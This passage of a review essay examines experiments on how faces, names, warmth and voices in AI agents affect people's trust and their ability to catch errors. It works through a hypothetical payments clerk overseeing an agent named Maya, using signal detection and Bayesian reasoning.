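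Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people rated the realistic presenters higher for expertise, integrity and benevolence. The paper's effect sizes convert to differences of roughly 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, which are small to medium. The difference in expertise may reflect particular videos more than realism, because the stylised man had the highest expertise rating of all four presenters (3.91 out of 5) and the stylised woman had the lowest (3.44).

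Baake and colleagues regard this as evidence against an uncanny valley, but comparing two levels of realism can't reveal a curve. They also reported no measure of eeriness. Viewers rated the "highly realistic" presenters only 2.90 out of 5 for realism on average, compared with 2.07 for the stylised ones, so neither kind may have been close to the valley. The researchers also didn't label the presenters as artificial, whereas the clerk knows that Maya is software. Still, the experiment shows that a firm can't assume a cartoon Maya will seem more trustworthy than a more lifelike one.

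*Have We Crossed the Uncanny Valley?* (Seymour, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) also found that observers who watched interviews with avatars controlled in real time rated the human-realistic avatar as more trustworthy than the less realistic one. Alipour and colleagues point out that the participants came from a professional design conference and that the host's personality and speaking style may have affected the ratings.

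With robots, however, Katharina Kühne and colleagues found the reverse in a 2024 online experiment. *The Uncanny Social Robot* (Robophilosophy) reports that as robots became more humanlike, people found them more uncanny and trusted them steadily less. Setting the robots in a social context raised trust overall but did not change the uncanny effect. Trust rose with realism among the avatars, and the difference may come from the medium or from how well each figure was made. Either way, how human an agent looks does not by itself predict whether people will trust it.

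### What people think of an avatar and what they intend to do

Sartore and Signori, in *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance* (2026), separated people's opinion of a source from their willingness to act on its message. They gave 338 women aged 40 to 80 a recommendation either to have a mammogram or to start psychotherapy. Each recommendation came, in the same words, from either a human professional or a hyper-realistic avatar of that person, clearly labelled as AI.

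On average, the women rated the avatar's trustworthiness at 5.08 out of 7 and the human's at 5.73, a difference of half a standard deviation. They also considered the avatar's message slightly less accurate. Yet they were about equally willing to act on the recommendation (4.82 for the avatar and 4.72 for the human). Calculated from these averages, the 95% confidence interval for the avatar's effect on willingness to act runs from about −0.15 to +0.27 standard deviations, so a large drop in willingness is unlikely.

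It is less clear that eeriness caused the lower trust. The avatar differed from the human in its label as well as its appearance, and many people might distrust medical advice from anything called AI. Sartore and Signori write that the avatar seemed eerier, but the human has the higher eeriness score in their table (5.25 against 4.38), so they may have scored the scale in reverse. The avatar's effect on intention also differed significantly between the two kinds of advice, so the average could combine a gain for one with a loss for the other.

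Sartore and Signori suggest that when a message matters to people personally, they think about its content rather than its source. They did not measure how much the message mattered to each woman or include a low-stakes message for comparison. But *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on AI advice about cybersecurity and public health. Trust based on competence and reliability best predicted whether people followed the advice, while trust based on feelings predicted it only when the risk was low. If unease works mainly through feelings, Maya's face might influence the clerk's decisions more for small payments than for large ones. This is a guess, because Su varied the wording of the advice and not a face.

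In an earlier experiment that better separated eeriness from the AI label, Dai and MacDorman (2021) showed 441 people a consultation with a virtual doctor in one of five versions, from a cartoon to a real person. Alipour and colleagues report that the 3D-animated versions were eerier than the cartoon or the real person, but eeriness did not significantly affect how competent the doctor seemed or whether people intended to follow the advice. A good bedside manner made people more willing to follow it. The sample was too small to rule out an effect of the doctor's appearance on whether people intended to follow the advice.

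In both medical experiments, people said whether they would follow advice that was presumably sound. Unchanged willingness to follow it is good for a health campaign, but some of the recommendations the clerk receives are wrong. Distrusting Maya doesn't protect a clerk who approves her payments anyway.

### Pictures, questionnaires and weeks of work

In 42 of the 53 studies in the review, participants only watched or read about an agent. This method lets a researcher test many faces cheaply and change a face while keeping everything else the same, which is difficult with a working robot. Such studies can show how people first react to an agent, and perhaps whether they would agree to use it.

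These studies are less useful for predicting how a clerk will treat Maya after several weeks. Most measure eeriness and trust in the same session, so a person who dislikes a face may rate it badly on both scales without holding a separate belief about the system's reliability. They also rarely include both correct and incorrect outputs, which researchers need to calculate the overseer's acceptance threshold (c) or discrimination (d′).

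Only seven of the 53 studies measured behaviour. In five of these, participants made decisions about pictures or imagined situations. In the other two, they played games with a robot in person, but the researchers measured how competent the robot seemed. None of the 53 measured trust through behaviour in a live encounter.

The two studies with live games appear to differ on how long a first impression lasts. In Paetzel and Castellano (2019), 48 people met a robot for about 20 minutes and found it more competent after playing with it. In Paetzel and colleagues (2020), people met a robot in three separate sessions. They formed a view of its competence within two minutes and kept that view.

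A simple model shows when a first impression should stop mattering. Suppose the clerk treats the first impression as if it were experience of 20 payments, and then updates it with each payment whose outcome becomes known:

estimated reliability = (20 × first impression + number of correct payments) ÷ (20 + number of payments)

Maya's eerie appearance leads one clerk to expect 80% of payments to be correct, while another clerk, who sees only a text log, expects 90%. After both see 500 payments, of which 475 are correct, their estimates are 94.4% and 94.8%, so the difference has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 0.4.

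This works only if the clerks find out which payments were correct. A clerk who never hears about a duplicate payment will count it as a success, and one who hears about no outcomes can judge the agent only by first impression. The model also covers only beliefs, not feelings. A clerk who knows that the agent is 94% reliable may still hurry through the work to get away from Maya's face until the unease fades, if it does.

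### Unease as a safeguard

An eerie face might seem useful if people tend to trust AI too much. Baake and colleagues describe the idea that discomfort protects people by prompting them to examine more carefully what an AI system tells them. They saw no sign of this in their own experiment, but they measured how trustworthy the presenters seemed, not how carefully people checked the message.

The review cites a 2019 brain-imaging study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues in support of this idea. According to the review, 21 people rated pictures of humans, robots and artificial humans, then chose whether they would rather receive a gift from a human or an artificial agent. Their reactions to the pictures predicted their choices. This is evidence that uncanny responses can influence a preference, but choosing a gift-giver is very different from looking for errors.

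The main problem with the argument is that Maya's face is the same whether a payment is right or wrong. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

P(faulty | eerie face) = P(faulty) × P(eerie face | faulty) ÷ P(eerie face)

Because Maya looks eerie every time, both probabilities on the right that involve her face are 1. If 10% of payments are faulty, the chance that this one is faulty is still 10% after the clerk has looked at her. Wariness caused by her face can make the clerk reject more payments, but it doesn't help the clerk choose which ones to reject.

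In the invented example near the start, the eerie face did the least harm when missing a fault was much worse than blocking a sound action. A firm in that position would benefit from any change that made its clerks stricter. But it could get the same benefit by requiring a second approval only for large transfers, whereas an eerie face would also make clerks stricter about a £20 stationery order.

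Unease might also lead the clerk to open the order book more often, which would improve discrimination between good and bad payments. None of the experiments described here tested this. Even if it happens, the extra checks would be spread over both kinds of payment. Suppose 20 of 1,000 payments are duplicates. An uneasy clerk who checks 200 extra payments at random will find 4 duplicates on average. If the software instead flagged 50 payments with similar invoice numbers, and 15 of them were duplicates, the clerk would find 15 by checking only those 50.

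The argument is stronger for a person choosing between agents. A badly made face could be a sign of a careless developer, in which case eeriness would be some evidence of how reliable the agent is. That evidence is weaker if the face is easy to fix without fixing the agent, and it may not be very hard. Slate (2015) describes a 2005 study in which an uncanny valley disappeared once researchers made the same pictures more attractive. In Mathur and Reichling's trust game, people sent the most money to the robots with the most human faces, without knowing how any of them would behave.

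## Experiments on faces, names and friendly style in AI advice

A designer who fixes the flaws in Maya's face removes one reason to distrust her, but still has to decide whether the agent needs a face, a name and a friendly manner at all. Psychologists have tested these features many times, but most of their experiments, like those on eeriness, include no mistakes for participants to catch. A few include bad advice, which makes them closer to the clerk's job.

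### What the pooled studies measured

In 2021, Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch pooled 187 effects from 78 studies of robots. Humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect overall, but most of the studies were about how people perceived robots. The features did not improve how well people performed tasks with them.

*The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) pooled 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between trust and humanlike features (appearance, movement, personality and voice). The link was stronger for software than for physical robots, and stronger for agents acting as servants than for those working as partners. In workplaces, appearance and personality mattered less than elsewhere, while voice mattered more. Maya is software, which suggests a stronger link, but she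 works in a firm, where her face may matter less than the way she speaks.

As in the counselling experiment described earlier, a pleasant conversation could raise ratings of both human likeness and trust, so adding a face may increase trust less than the correlation suggests.

Research on health chatbots shows the gap between attitudes and behaviour more clearly. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments on how such chatbots communicate. Better communication improved people's evaluations of a chatbot by a Hedges' g of 0.45, but its effect on use was only 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero. If scores follow bell curves, the average person with the better communicator rated it higher than about 67% of the comparison group did, but used it more than only about 54% of them. Use also differs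 from reliance, since a person can consult a chatbot every day and ignore half of its answers.

Perhaps behaviour changes little because people already treat a useful agent much like a useful person. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports similar functional behaviour towards agents and people but less moral concern for agents. If the clerk already reads a text log much like a note from a competent colleague, adding the name Maya would change the clerk's behaviour less.

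### The same chatbot with and without a human manner

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test of a humanlike manner. In two studies, 3,500 people in ten countries chatted in their own languages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The conversations lasted four or five minutes and covered everyday topics such as food and cooking. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

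The 1,100 people in the first study all used the same chatbot. About 68% rated it at least somewhat humanlike, and 75% gave ratings on the "conscious" side of the scale. But when asked to explain in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants more often wrote about the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). The percentages for the written answers are rough, because an AI model sorted them and the two people who labelled a sample to check it often disagreed. Still, people seem to express beliefs about a machine's mind on a rating scale that few would have volunteered.

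About 80% said they would prefer an even more humanlike system, so a firm that chooses based only on its clerks' preferences may well choose Maya.

For the second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They made four versions of the chatbot by varying two groups of features separately:

- **Design.** The humanlike version had a human emoji, a local first name such as Alex, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. The plain version had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral, even replies.
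- **Sociability.** The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The plain version kept to facts and the task.

On a five-point scale, humanlike design raised ratings of human likeness by 0.21, sociability raised them by 0.18, and the two together raised them by 0.386. The combined effect, about a third of a standard deviation, is almost exactly the sum of the separate ones, so each group of features seems to work without the other. The changes did not make the chatbot seem significantly more intelligent or competent.

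Participants then played a trust game with the chatbot, starting with 100 points worth 2.5 US cents each. They sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (t = 0.038, p = 0.97). With about 600 people in each of these groups, the true difference is probably smaller than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly either.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but it does not contradict the pooled correlations. Suppose that seeing an agent as humanlike makes people trust it, and that the correlation between the two is 0.3, a common benchmark for a moderate correlation. Raising perceived human likeness by 0.32 standard deviations would then raise trust by 0.32 × 0.3, or about 0.10 standard deviations. The trust game was too small to rule out an effect that small. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did find that people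 who anthropomorphised the chatbot more tended to trust it more. Even if that link is causal, a name and a warm manner change perceived human likeness too little to have much effect on trust.

People did write more to the most humanlike version, apparently because it wrote more to them. A clerk who chats with Maya may therefore have less time for the order book.

The average also combines different results from different countries. In Brazil, humanlike features raised self-reported trust, the wish to use the system again and the sense that it would make a good friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but little sociability lowered all three compared with the plainest version. The first study had found a similar divide. People in a group of countries that included Brazil rated the chatbot's human likeness at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.29 in a group that included Japan.

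The country results are exploratory, however. Six countries and three humanlike versions give 18 comparisons for each outcome, so about one would reach significance by chance even if the features had no effect. Each comparison had only about 100 people per version. The Japanese participants used a chatbot with a first name and slang but no warmth, an unusual combination that may have put them off for reasons that do not apply to Maya.

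The clerk's employer can learn only a limited amount from this experiment, because participants made small talk by text and had no work to check. All four versions ran on the same fluent model, so the experiment compared a humanlike chatbot with a somewhat less humanlike one. A bare log of payments would differ more from either than they did from each other. Like other trust games with a single partner, this one can reveal a change in something like the acceptance threshold (c), but not in discrimination (d′).

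### Names and good intentions

A name may matter more when people decide whether to take advice about money. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) describes research co-written by Erik Hermann of the European University Viadrina. People were far more willing to accept financial advice from a romantic partner than from an AI program, mainly because they felt the partner cared about them. They were more willing to trust the program when it had a humanlike name or was presented as a tool that supported a human adviser.

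Willingness to accept advice is again closer to a measure of how readily people accept advice than of how well they tell good advice from bad. But the explanation matters for the clerk, because feeling that somebody cares is not a reason to think an invoice number is correct.

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division. The researchers showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant with either one or three functions, and with or without a brief rationale. Showing three functions made the assistant seem more versatile but had no reliable effect on the other five outcomes. Among participants who rated the assistant equally intelligent, those who rated it more humanlike also rated it more benevolent, but did not reliably rate it higher on ability or integrity.

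Mao and colleagues collected these ratings at the same time, so anthropomorphism may not have caused the belief in good intentions. But the pattern would explain why the humanlike chatbot in the six-country study received no extra money, since it seemed more human but no more competent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues themselves suggest that humanlike design may raise trust more effectively when it also makes a system seem capable or committed to the user's goals.

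If so, Maya would be riskiest if her manner made her sound expert. A warm greeting may convince the clerk that she means well, but the clerk may be more likely to skip checking an invoice if Maya confidently explains how she matched it to an order.

### Explanations from a humanlike agent

Designers often add both explanations and humanlike cues, hoping each will increase trust. *Trust Formation in AI Delegation* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the combination in agents that act on a user's behalf. In an online experiment with 900 people, humanlike cues reduced trust in an agent that explained itself. But in a laboratory experiment with 57 people, participants trusted the agent with both features most.

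Li and colleagues link the difference to how deeply people engaged with the agent. They used eye tracking in the laboratory to measure participants' attention to the social cues. A person in a quiet room with an experimenter nearby may read an explanation and look at the face, while someone doing an online study at home may find the face distracting. This account is plausible, but the two settings also differed in other ways, including who took part, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

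The experiments also differed in size. If each of the four combinations of features had its own group of participants, each group had about 225 people online and about 14 in the laboratory. A difference between two groups would then have to reach about 0.18 standard deviations to be significant online, but nearly 0.8 in the laboratory. Small experiments that reach significance tend to overstate an effect, so the online result deserves more weight.

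*Delegation of Purchasing Tasks* (Deng, Li and Zhang, 2024), a trial registration by three of the same researchers, describes a matching plan in which participants would deal with a shopping agent and then play a trust game with it. The planned outcomes included subjective trust, trusting behaviour and the agent's perceived ability, but not whether people noticed a bad purchase. These measures could miss a fall in d′, for example if a face made people read the explanation less carefully.

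A shopper also delegates a task before the agent has done any work, so the shopper has only its manner and promises to judge by. The clerk decides after the work is done and can compare the payment with the order. Humanlike cues might therefore influence the decision to give Maya a job more than the decision to approve her work.

### Agents that make mistakes

In *More human-likeness, more trust?*, Kulms and Kopp (2019) had people work towards a joint goal with a computer, a virtual character or a human agent that gave them advice. People said they trusted the more humanlike agents more. But whether they took the advice depended only on how good it was, not on how humanlike the agent was.

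This result is reassuring for a firm that wants to use Maya. If people had become more lenient towards humanlike agents, they should have adopted more of the agents' advice. If they had stopped thinking about the advice, its quality should have mattered less. The experiment found neither effect, though it could have missed a modest change in either direction.

The implications for discrimination depend on how the quality of the advice varied. If each agent was consistently good or consistently bad, participants only had to learn which kind each one was. The clerk's problem is harder because Maya is nearly always right, and the clerk has to find the particular payment on which she is wrong. A person could be excellent at ranking advisers by their record and still have a d′ of zero on a single adviser's individual outputs.

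In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) found that people's trust held up better for humanlike agents as initially good advice got worse, an effect they called trust resilience. Under the betrayal argument described by INSEAD Knowledge, trust should instead fall more for humanlike agents, because a failure would hurt more when the agent seems to have a will of its own.

Whether resilience is good depends on why the agent failed. Suppose, using the updating model from the discussion of first impressions, that two clerks each expect 95% of payments to be correct. One gives that expectation the weight of 20 past payments. The other, who works with Maya, gives it the weight of 60, so this clerk's expectation falls more slowly after Maya's mistakes.

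| What happens | True reliability | Estimate with a weight of 20 | Estimate with a weight of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two errors in five payments, by bad luck | 95% | 88% | 92% |
| Twenty errors in forty payments, after a faulty update | 50% | 65% | 77% |

Resilient trust keeps the clerk's estimate closer to the truth after an unlucky run, but after a faulty update it leaves the clerk expecting 77% of payments to be correct when only half are. Oversight exists largely for cases like the faulty update, so resilient trust is a doubtful benefit for an overseer, even if it keeps customers loyal.

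The effect may not be reliable. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tried to replicate it with a vocabulary task. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from four agents: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The accuracy of the agents' recommendations fell in stages from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. Trust declined differently across the agents, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence of resilience for any of them.

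With four agents and four levels of reliability, each person saw only about six words in each combination. That is little data for tracking one person's trust, and with 60 people, a modest buffering effect could have gone undetected. A large, general effect that would make humanlike agents dangerous whenever they become less reliable looks less likely.

The task followed the judge-advisor design, so researchers can calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) from such data. They can also separate d′ from c at the two middle accuracy levels by comparing how often people accepted right and wrong recommendations. This is impossible at the extremes, where the agent's recommendations are all right or all wrong. A falling trust rating would not separate d′ from c either, since people may grow equally suspicious of all the agent's answers.

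### A warm chatbot and the decision to verify

The clerk can also look things up, which few of these experiments allowed. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot and let them check its answers however they liked. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, and the chatbot was wrong on three. One question asked which investment firm had recently committed a $5 billion fund to India. The chatbot answered BlackRock, but no firm had done so.

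Roughly half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used a warm one. To keep the content equal, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could click a button to open a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Recording visits is more reliable than asking people afterwards whether they checked.

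When the answer was wrong, people agreed more with the warm chatbot than with the neutral one, even though they could search with one click. This is overreliance in the strict sense. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was objectively worse.

The increase could still reflect either a more lenient threshold or poorer discrimination. The invented figures below show how to distinguish the two.

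| Chatbot | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 85% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.52 |
| Warm, if people only become more lenient | 90% | 60% | 1.0 | −0.77 |
| Warm, if people also discriminate less well | 85% | 60% | 0.8 | −0.64 |

The two warm rows differ only in how many right answers people accepted. Yazan and colleagues recorded agreement with both right and wrong answers, so their design can separate the explanations, but the experiment was barely large enough to do so. Each group gave about 300 responses to right answers, so the margin of error on the difference between the groups is at least five percentage points, which is as large as the difference in the table. The true margin is wider because each person answered several questions. If the experiment found that warmth raised agreement only with wrong answers, that would therefore be weak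 evidence that warmth made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The contrast in warmth was also modest. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Even the neutral score was above the middle of the scale. A text log with no conversational manner might have produced a larger contrast.

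Participants' trust in chatbots was a better predictor of checking than the properties of the answer were, and the chatbot's warmth did not determine whether they checked. Some participants checked every answer, wrongly assuming that the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others never checked because they saw no reason to doubt it. Neither group chose what to check based on how doubtful an answer was, although checking helps most when an answer is doubtful.

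Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, when every participant had seen three wrong answers, although they describe the trust that predicted checking as something people brought to the task. Participants who checked and found the chatbot's errors may have reported less trust as a result, so the link could partly reflect an effect of checking on trust.

The source people consulted seems to have mattered more than whether they searched. Those who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web pages were not. The choice of questions probably contributed. The researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers and the other wrong options from common misleading search results, so a quick search was likely to turn up the same mistake. The clerk's order book is a better check because it does not repeat errors from the web, although a duplicate order could still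 mislead.

Yazan and colleagues began with 231 participants and excluded those who seemed not to be trying, including people who copied the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. That is sensible in a study of how people weigh an answer, but it removes some of the most extreme overreliance. A firm cannot exclude a clerk's rushed approvals from its accounts, so the results look slightly better than everyday practice.

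The share of wrong answers was also far higher than the clerk would see. When half of the answers are wrong, people have repeated chances to become suspicious, but a clerk who sees 2% wrong can go weeks without catching an error and conclude that there are none. Warmth might have more influence at that lower rate, or it might add little if the clerk is already in the habit of approving everything.

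### Experience and knowledge

After the first month, the clerk will have spent more time with Maya than most participants in this research spent with any agent. Experience could protect the clerk, but different kinds of experience may have different effects.

Frequent use does not seem to stop people from seeing chatbots as humanlike. In the ten-country study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference in anthropomorphism between heavy and light users of AI. Anthropomorphism was highest among people aged around 48 and lower among younger and older people.

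In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who used chatbots regularly knew more about them (r = .41) but also trusted them more (r = .33). These tendencies may have opposing effects on oversight, because people who knew more gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong, whereas people who trusted chatbots by default were less inclined to check. A firm's most frequent AI users may therefore not be its best overseers.

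Knowledgeable people seem to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confirming this would require showing that they accepted at least as many right answers as others did, because people who merely distrusted everything would also reject good answers. In an exploratory analysis, Mao and colleagues found another possible benefit of knowledge: people with better AI literacy responded more strongly to the display of what their assistant could do. Noticing what an agent can do may help an overseer anticipate where it will fail, although the experiment did not test that.

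Knowing about chatbots in general is different from knowing a particular agent's errors. A clerk who has seen Maya misread handwritten invoice numbers can check those more closely and leave printed ones alone, which should raise d′. None of these experiments followed people for long enough to show how much of this they learn, or whether a humanlike presentation speeds up or slows down the learning.

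### Perceived risk

Humanlike presentation could also change how risky an approval feels. In their experiment on financial decision support, Reani and colleagues found that people who saw the system as more humanlike also perceived less risk, and that trust accounted for the link. Financial knowledge altered this relationship. In some earlier studies, experts saw less risk because they relied less on superficial cues, while in others they saw more risk when the stakes were high, so it is hard to predict whether an experienced clerk would be more or less susceptible than a new one.

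Signal detection theory shows how a feeling of safety could affect approvals. When the curves for sound and faulty actions are equally wide, the best threshold is:

c = −ln(β*) ÷ d′

β* is the strength of evidence needed to block an action. If Maya's manner makes the clerk feel that catching an error matters only half as much, β* doubles and c falls by ln(2) ÷ d′, which is about 0.39 for a clerk with a d′ of 1.8.

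In the invented example near the start, the clerk with the text log had a c of −0.38. Halving the perceived stakes would lower it to −0.77, close to the value for the friendly face. The clerk would be just as good at telling good payments from bad, but would let through about 44 out of 100 faulty payments instead of 30. Ratings of perceived risk cannot show whether people make this adjustment, because the ratings do not record which faulty payments people approve.

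## Experiments on AI voices

A voice makes an agent seem more human and also changes how an overseer takes in information. A clerk reading the text log can look straight at an invoice number and compare it with one from an hour ago, while a clerk listening to Maya has to wait for the number and remember it. If Maya describes each payment in 60 words and speaks 150 words a minute, the clerk needs 80 minutes to listen to 200 descriptions.

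Sonja Utz, of the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Germany, gives two reasons why people may check speech less well than text. In conversation, they tend to assume that what they hear is true and don't ask for a source. They also can't go back over speech as they can with text, so they are more likely to miss a contradiction. Tone may add to the problem, because a voice can sound confident when the answer is wrong.

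### False answers in speech and text

*Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024) compared written and spoken answers in two experiments, each with about 400 people in Germany. Participants received six answers to everyday questions, either as search-engine results or as recordings of a smart speaker reading the same words. Half of the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf. Participants rated each answer's credibility from 1 to 7.

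| Experiment and format | Accurate answers | False answers | Difference | Difference ÷ spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, text | 5.79 | 5.16 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| First, speech | 5.79 | 5.48 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Second, text | 5.84 | 5.24 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Second, speech | 5.94 | 5.56 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The last column is a rough equivalent of d′. It understates how well each person discriminated, because the spread includes differences in how generously people rate everything. The formats can still be usefully compared. In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate answers from false ones when they heard them.

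In the first experiment, speech raised only the ratings of false answers. If it had only made people more lenient, the ratings of accurate answers should have risen by a similar amount. But accurate answers already averaged nearly 6 out of 7, which left less room for their ratings to rise.

Listeners also paid less attention to missing sources. In the first experiment, readers rated unsourced answers about as low as those from a poor source (5.37 and 5.30), while listeners rated them as highly as those from a reputable source (5.79 and 5.80). Listeners did much the same in the second experiment, but readers didn't penalise missing sources either, so the difference between the formats was no longer significant. A clerk might similarly miss that Maya never mentioned an order number, whereas an empty field in a log is easier to see.

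*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 1,222 participants received the same information as an encyclopedia page, as an answer that a chatbot typed out on screen, or from a voice assistant. Half of the passages contained errors, including contradictions that a reader could spot without knowing the subject. One passage advised making loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed.

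In both experiments, people were again worse at telling accurate passages from inaccurate ones with the voice than with the page. Results for the chatbot's typed answers were less consistent. In the first experiment, people did better with the chatbot than with the voice, and about as well as with the page. In the second, they did worse with the chatbot than with the page, and about as badly as with the voice. Brand names such as Alexa and Wikipedia made no significant difference.

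Anderl and colleagues conclude that reading helps people notice errors and that a conversational manner makes them less alert. But participants saw the chatbot's text appear in a video, and having to follow the video's pace may have disrupted their reading even if the conversational manner had no effect.

Participants said they trusted online encyclopedias more than voice assistants or chatbots, but they found the same passages more credible when the voice assistant spoke them. Listeners reported about as much mental effort as readers, so they don't seem to have noticed that they were checking less well.

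These were passive tasks about general knowledge, and in the first experiment the researchers excluded 44 people who had looked up facts online. The clerk, by contrast, can open the order book and should catch a duplicate in either format by checking every payment against it. Speech is more of a risk when the clerk relies on Maya's account of a payment to decide whether to check it.

### Speech alongside text

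A designer could show the clerk Maya's words on screen while Maya speaks. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested text and speech together with 2,165 American adults and a simulated language model. Participants asked it 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. All of them saw the answers on screen, and about half also heard a synthetic voice read them.

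Participants who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They could still reread the text, so losing access to it can't explain the effect. They also rated the system as more humanlike, but only by about 0.17 standard deviations, a figure converted from the test statistic. The voice did not change how trustworthy people rated the system overall or whether they said they would verify the answers elsewhere.

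*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same comparison with 1,530 Americans aged 18 to 78. Speech again raised perceived accuracy, and Google Research reports that the effect did not differ between generations. A firm therefore has little reason to expect younger clerks to be unaffected.

Neither experiment compared right answers with wrong ones, so the higher ratings could reflect a more lenient threshold, poorer discrimination between the two, or both. Gaiser and Utz's results suggest that discrimination may get worse, but their listeners had no text to read. A better test for Maya would include wrong answers and compare speech alone, text alone and the two together.

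Hearing information instead of reading it may also affect how people weigh risks. In research described by the University of Chicago, people who heard about a fairly new technology thought its benefits outweighed its risks by a bigger margin than people who read about it. In the 2024 experiment by Cohn and colleagues, the voice had no overall effect on perceived risk, but participants were asked how risky a wrong answer would be, not how likely it was.

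### Confidence in a voice

Human speech contains some clues to how hard a speaker is finding a sentence. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026) cites research by Bergey and DeDeo showing that people slow down and hesitate before more surprising words. A synthetic voice that reads everything evenly lacks this clue, so it sounds as certain when it misreads an invoice number as when it reads one correctly.

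Other features of a voice affect credibility even though they are unrelated to the content. USC Today describes research by Newman and Schwarz in which speakers seemed less credible when the sound quality was poor. A firm could therefore make Maya more convincing, but no more accurate, by buying better loudspeakers.

Cohn and colleagues recommend using a voice only when a model is likely to be right, or else making the voice sound uncertain when the model is. Unlike Maya's face, which looks the same for every payment, a hesitation could vary with the quality of her work. Suppose that 10% of payments are faulty, and that Maya hesitates over 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule:

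P(faulty | hesitation) = (0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 40%

If the voice doesn't hesitate, the chance of a fault falls to about 5%. The clerk could then spend more time on the doubtful payments, which should raise d′. If the developer adds pauses at random to make the voice sound natural, the chance of a fault stays at 10% whether or not the voice hesitates, and the clerk learns to ignore a cue that might have been useful.

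The method works only if the agent is more uncertain when it is more likely to be wrong, and it would not expose an agent that was deliberately misleading the clerk. A written warning could give the clerk the same information, and the clerk could sort payments by that warning.

### Whether humanlike voices seem eerie

Kühne, Fischer and Zhou (2020), in *The Human Takes It All*, expected voices to have their own uncanny valley. They played 95 adults short clips of the same five lines spoken by three female voices: IBM's Watson speech software, the humanoid robot Sophia and a human. Participants rated the human voice higher on every positive quality, including confidence and trustworthiness, and found its speaker the least eerie. The more humanlike a voice or speaker seemed, the less eerie people found the speaker.

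This contradicts the prediction, but three voices are too few to trace a curve, and both synthetic voices could lie on the same side of an uncanny valley. The researchers measured eeriness with a single question and left seven people with extreme ratings out of the statistical analysis, which could have hidden a strong reaction in a minority. The lines came from interviews with Sophia and included a joke about taking over the world, which would sound odd in any of the voices.

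*Robot Voices in Daily Life* reports a similar result with more voices. In its experiment, 25 listeners rated 13 synthetic male voices and liked them more the more human they sounded. Ratings of liking can miss eeriness, but these give designers no reason to choose a robotic voice to make listeners comfortable. A cloned voice that listeners can't distinguish from a real one should cause no unease by its sound alone.

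A voice without a body also can't clash with a face. If Maya's face is visibly artificial, a perfectly natural voice could make the mismatch more obvious, although Diel and colleagues found no significant pooled effect of such mismatches.

### Liking one voice and following another

People may like a humanlike voice and still be less willing to do what it recommends. Scott-Sharoni (2025), in *Challenging the Benefit of Anthropomorphism on Human-AI Collaboration with AI Voice Agents*, a doctoral dissertation at Georgia Tech, compared two extreme versions of a voice agent, one robotic and one humanlike, in four experiments:

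- **Trivia.** Participants answered a question, learned the agent's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they found the agent, the less often they changed their answer, although they also liked it more.
- **Moral judgements.** Participants considered problems such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them. They followed the humanlike agent less than the robotic one, whether the agent's own position was moral or not.
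- **Prisoner's dilemma.** In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Participants cooperated less and less with the humanlike agent and retaliated against it even when this lowered their own score. With the robotic agent, cooperation stayed steady.
- **Automated driving.** Participants preferred the humanlike agent, but whether they complied depended on the agent, its driving style and the situation.

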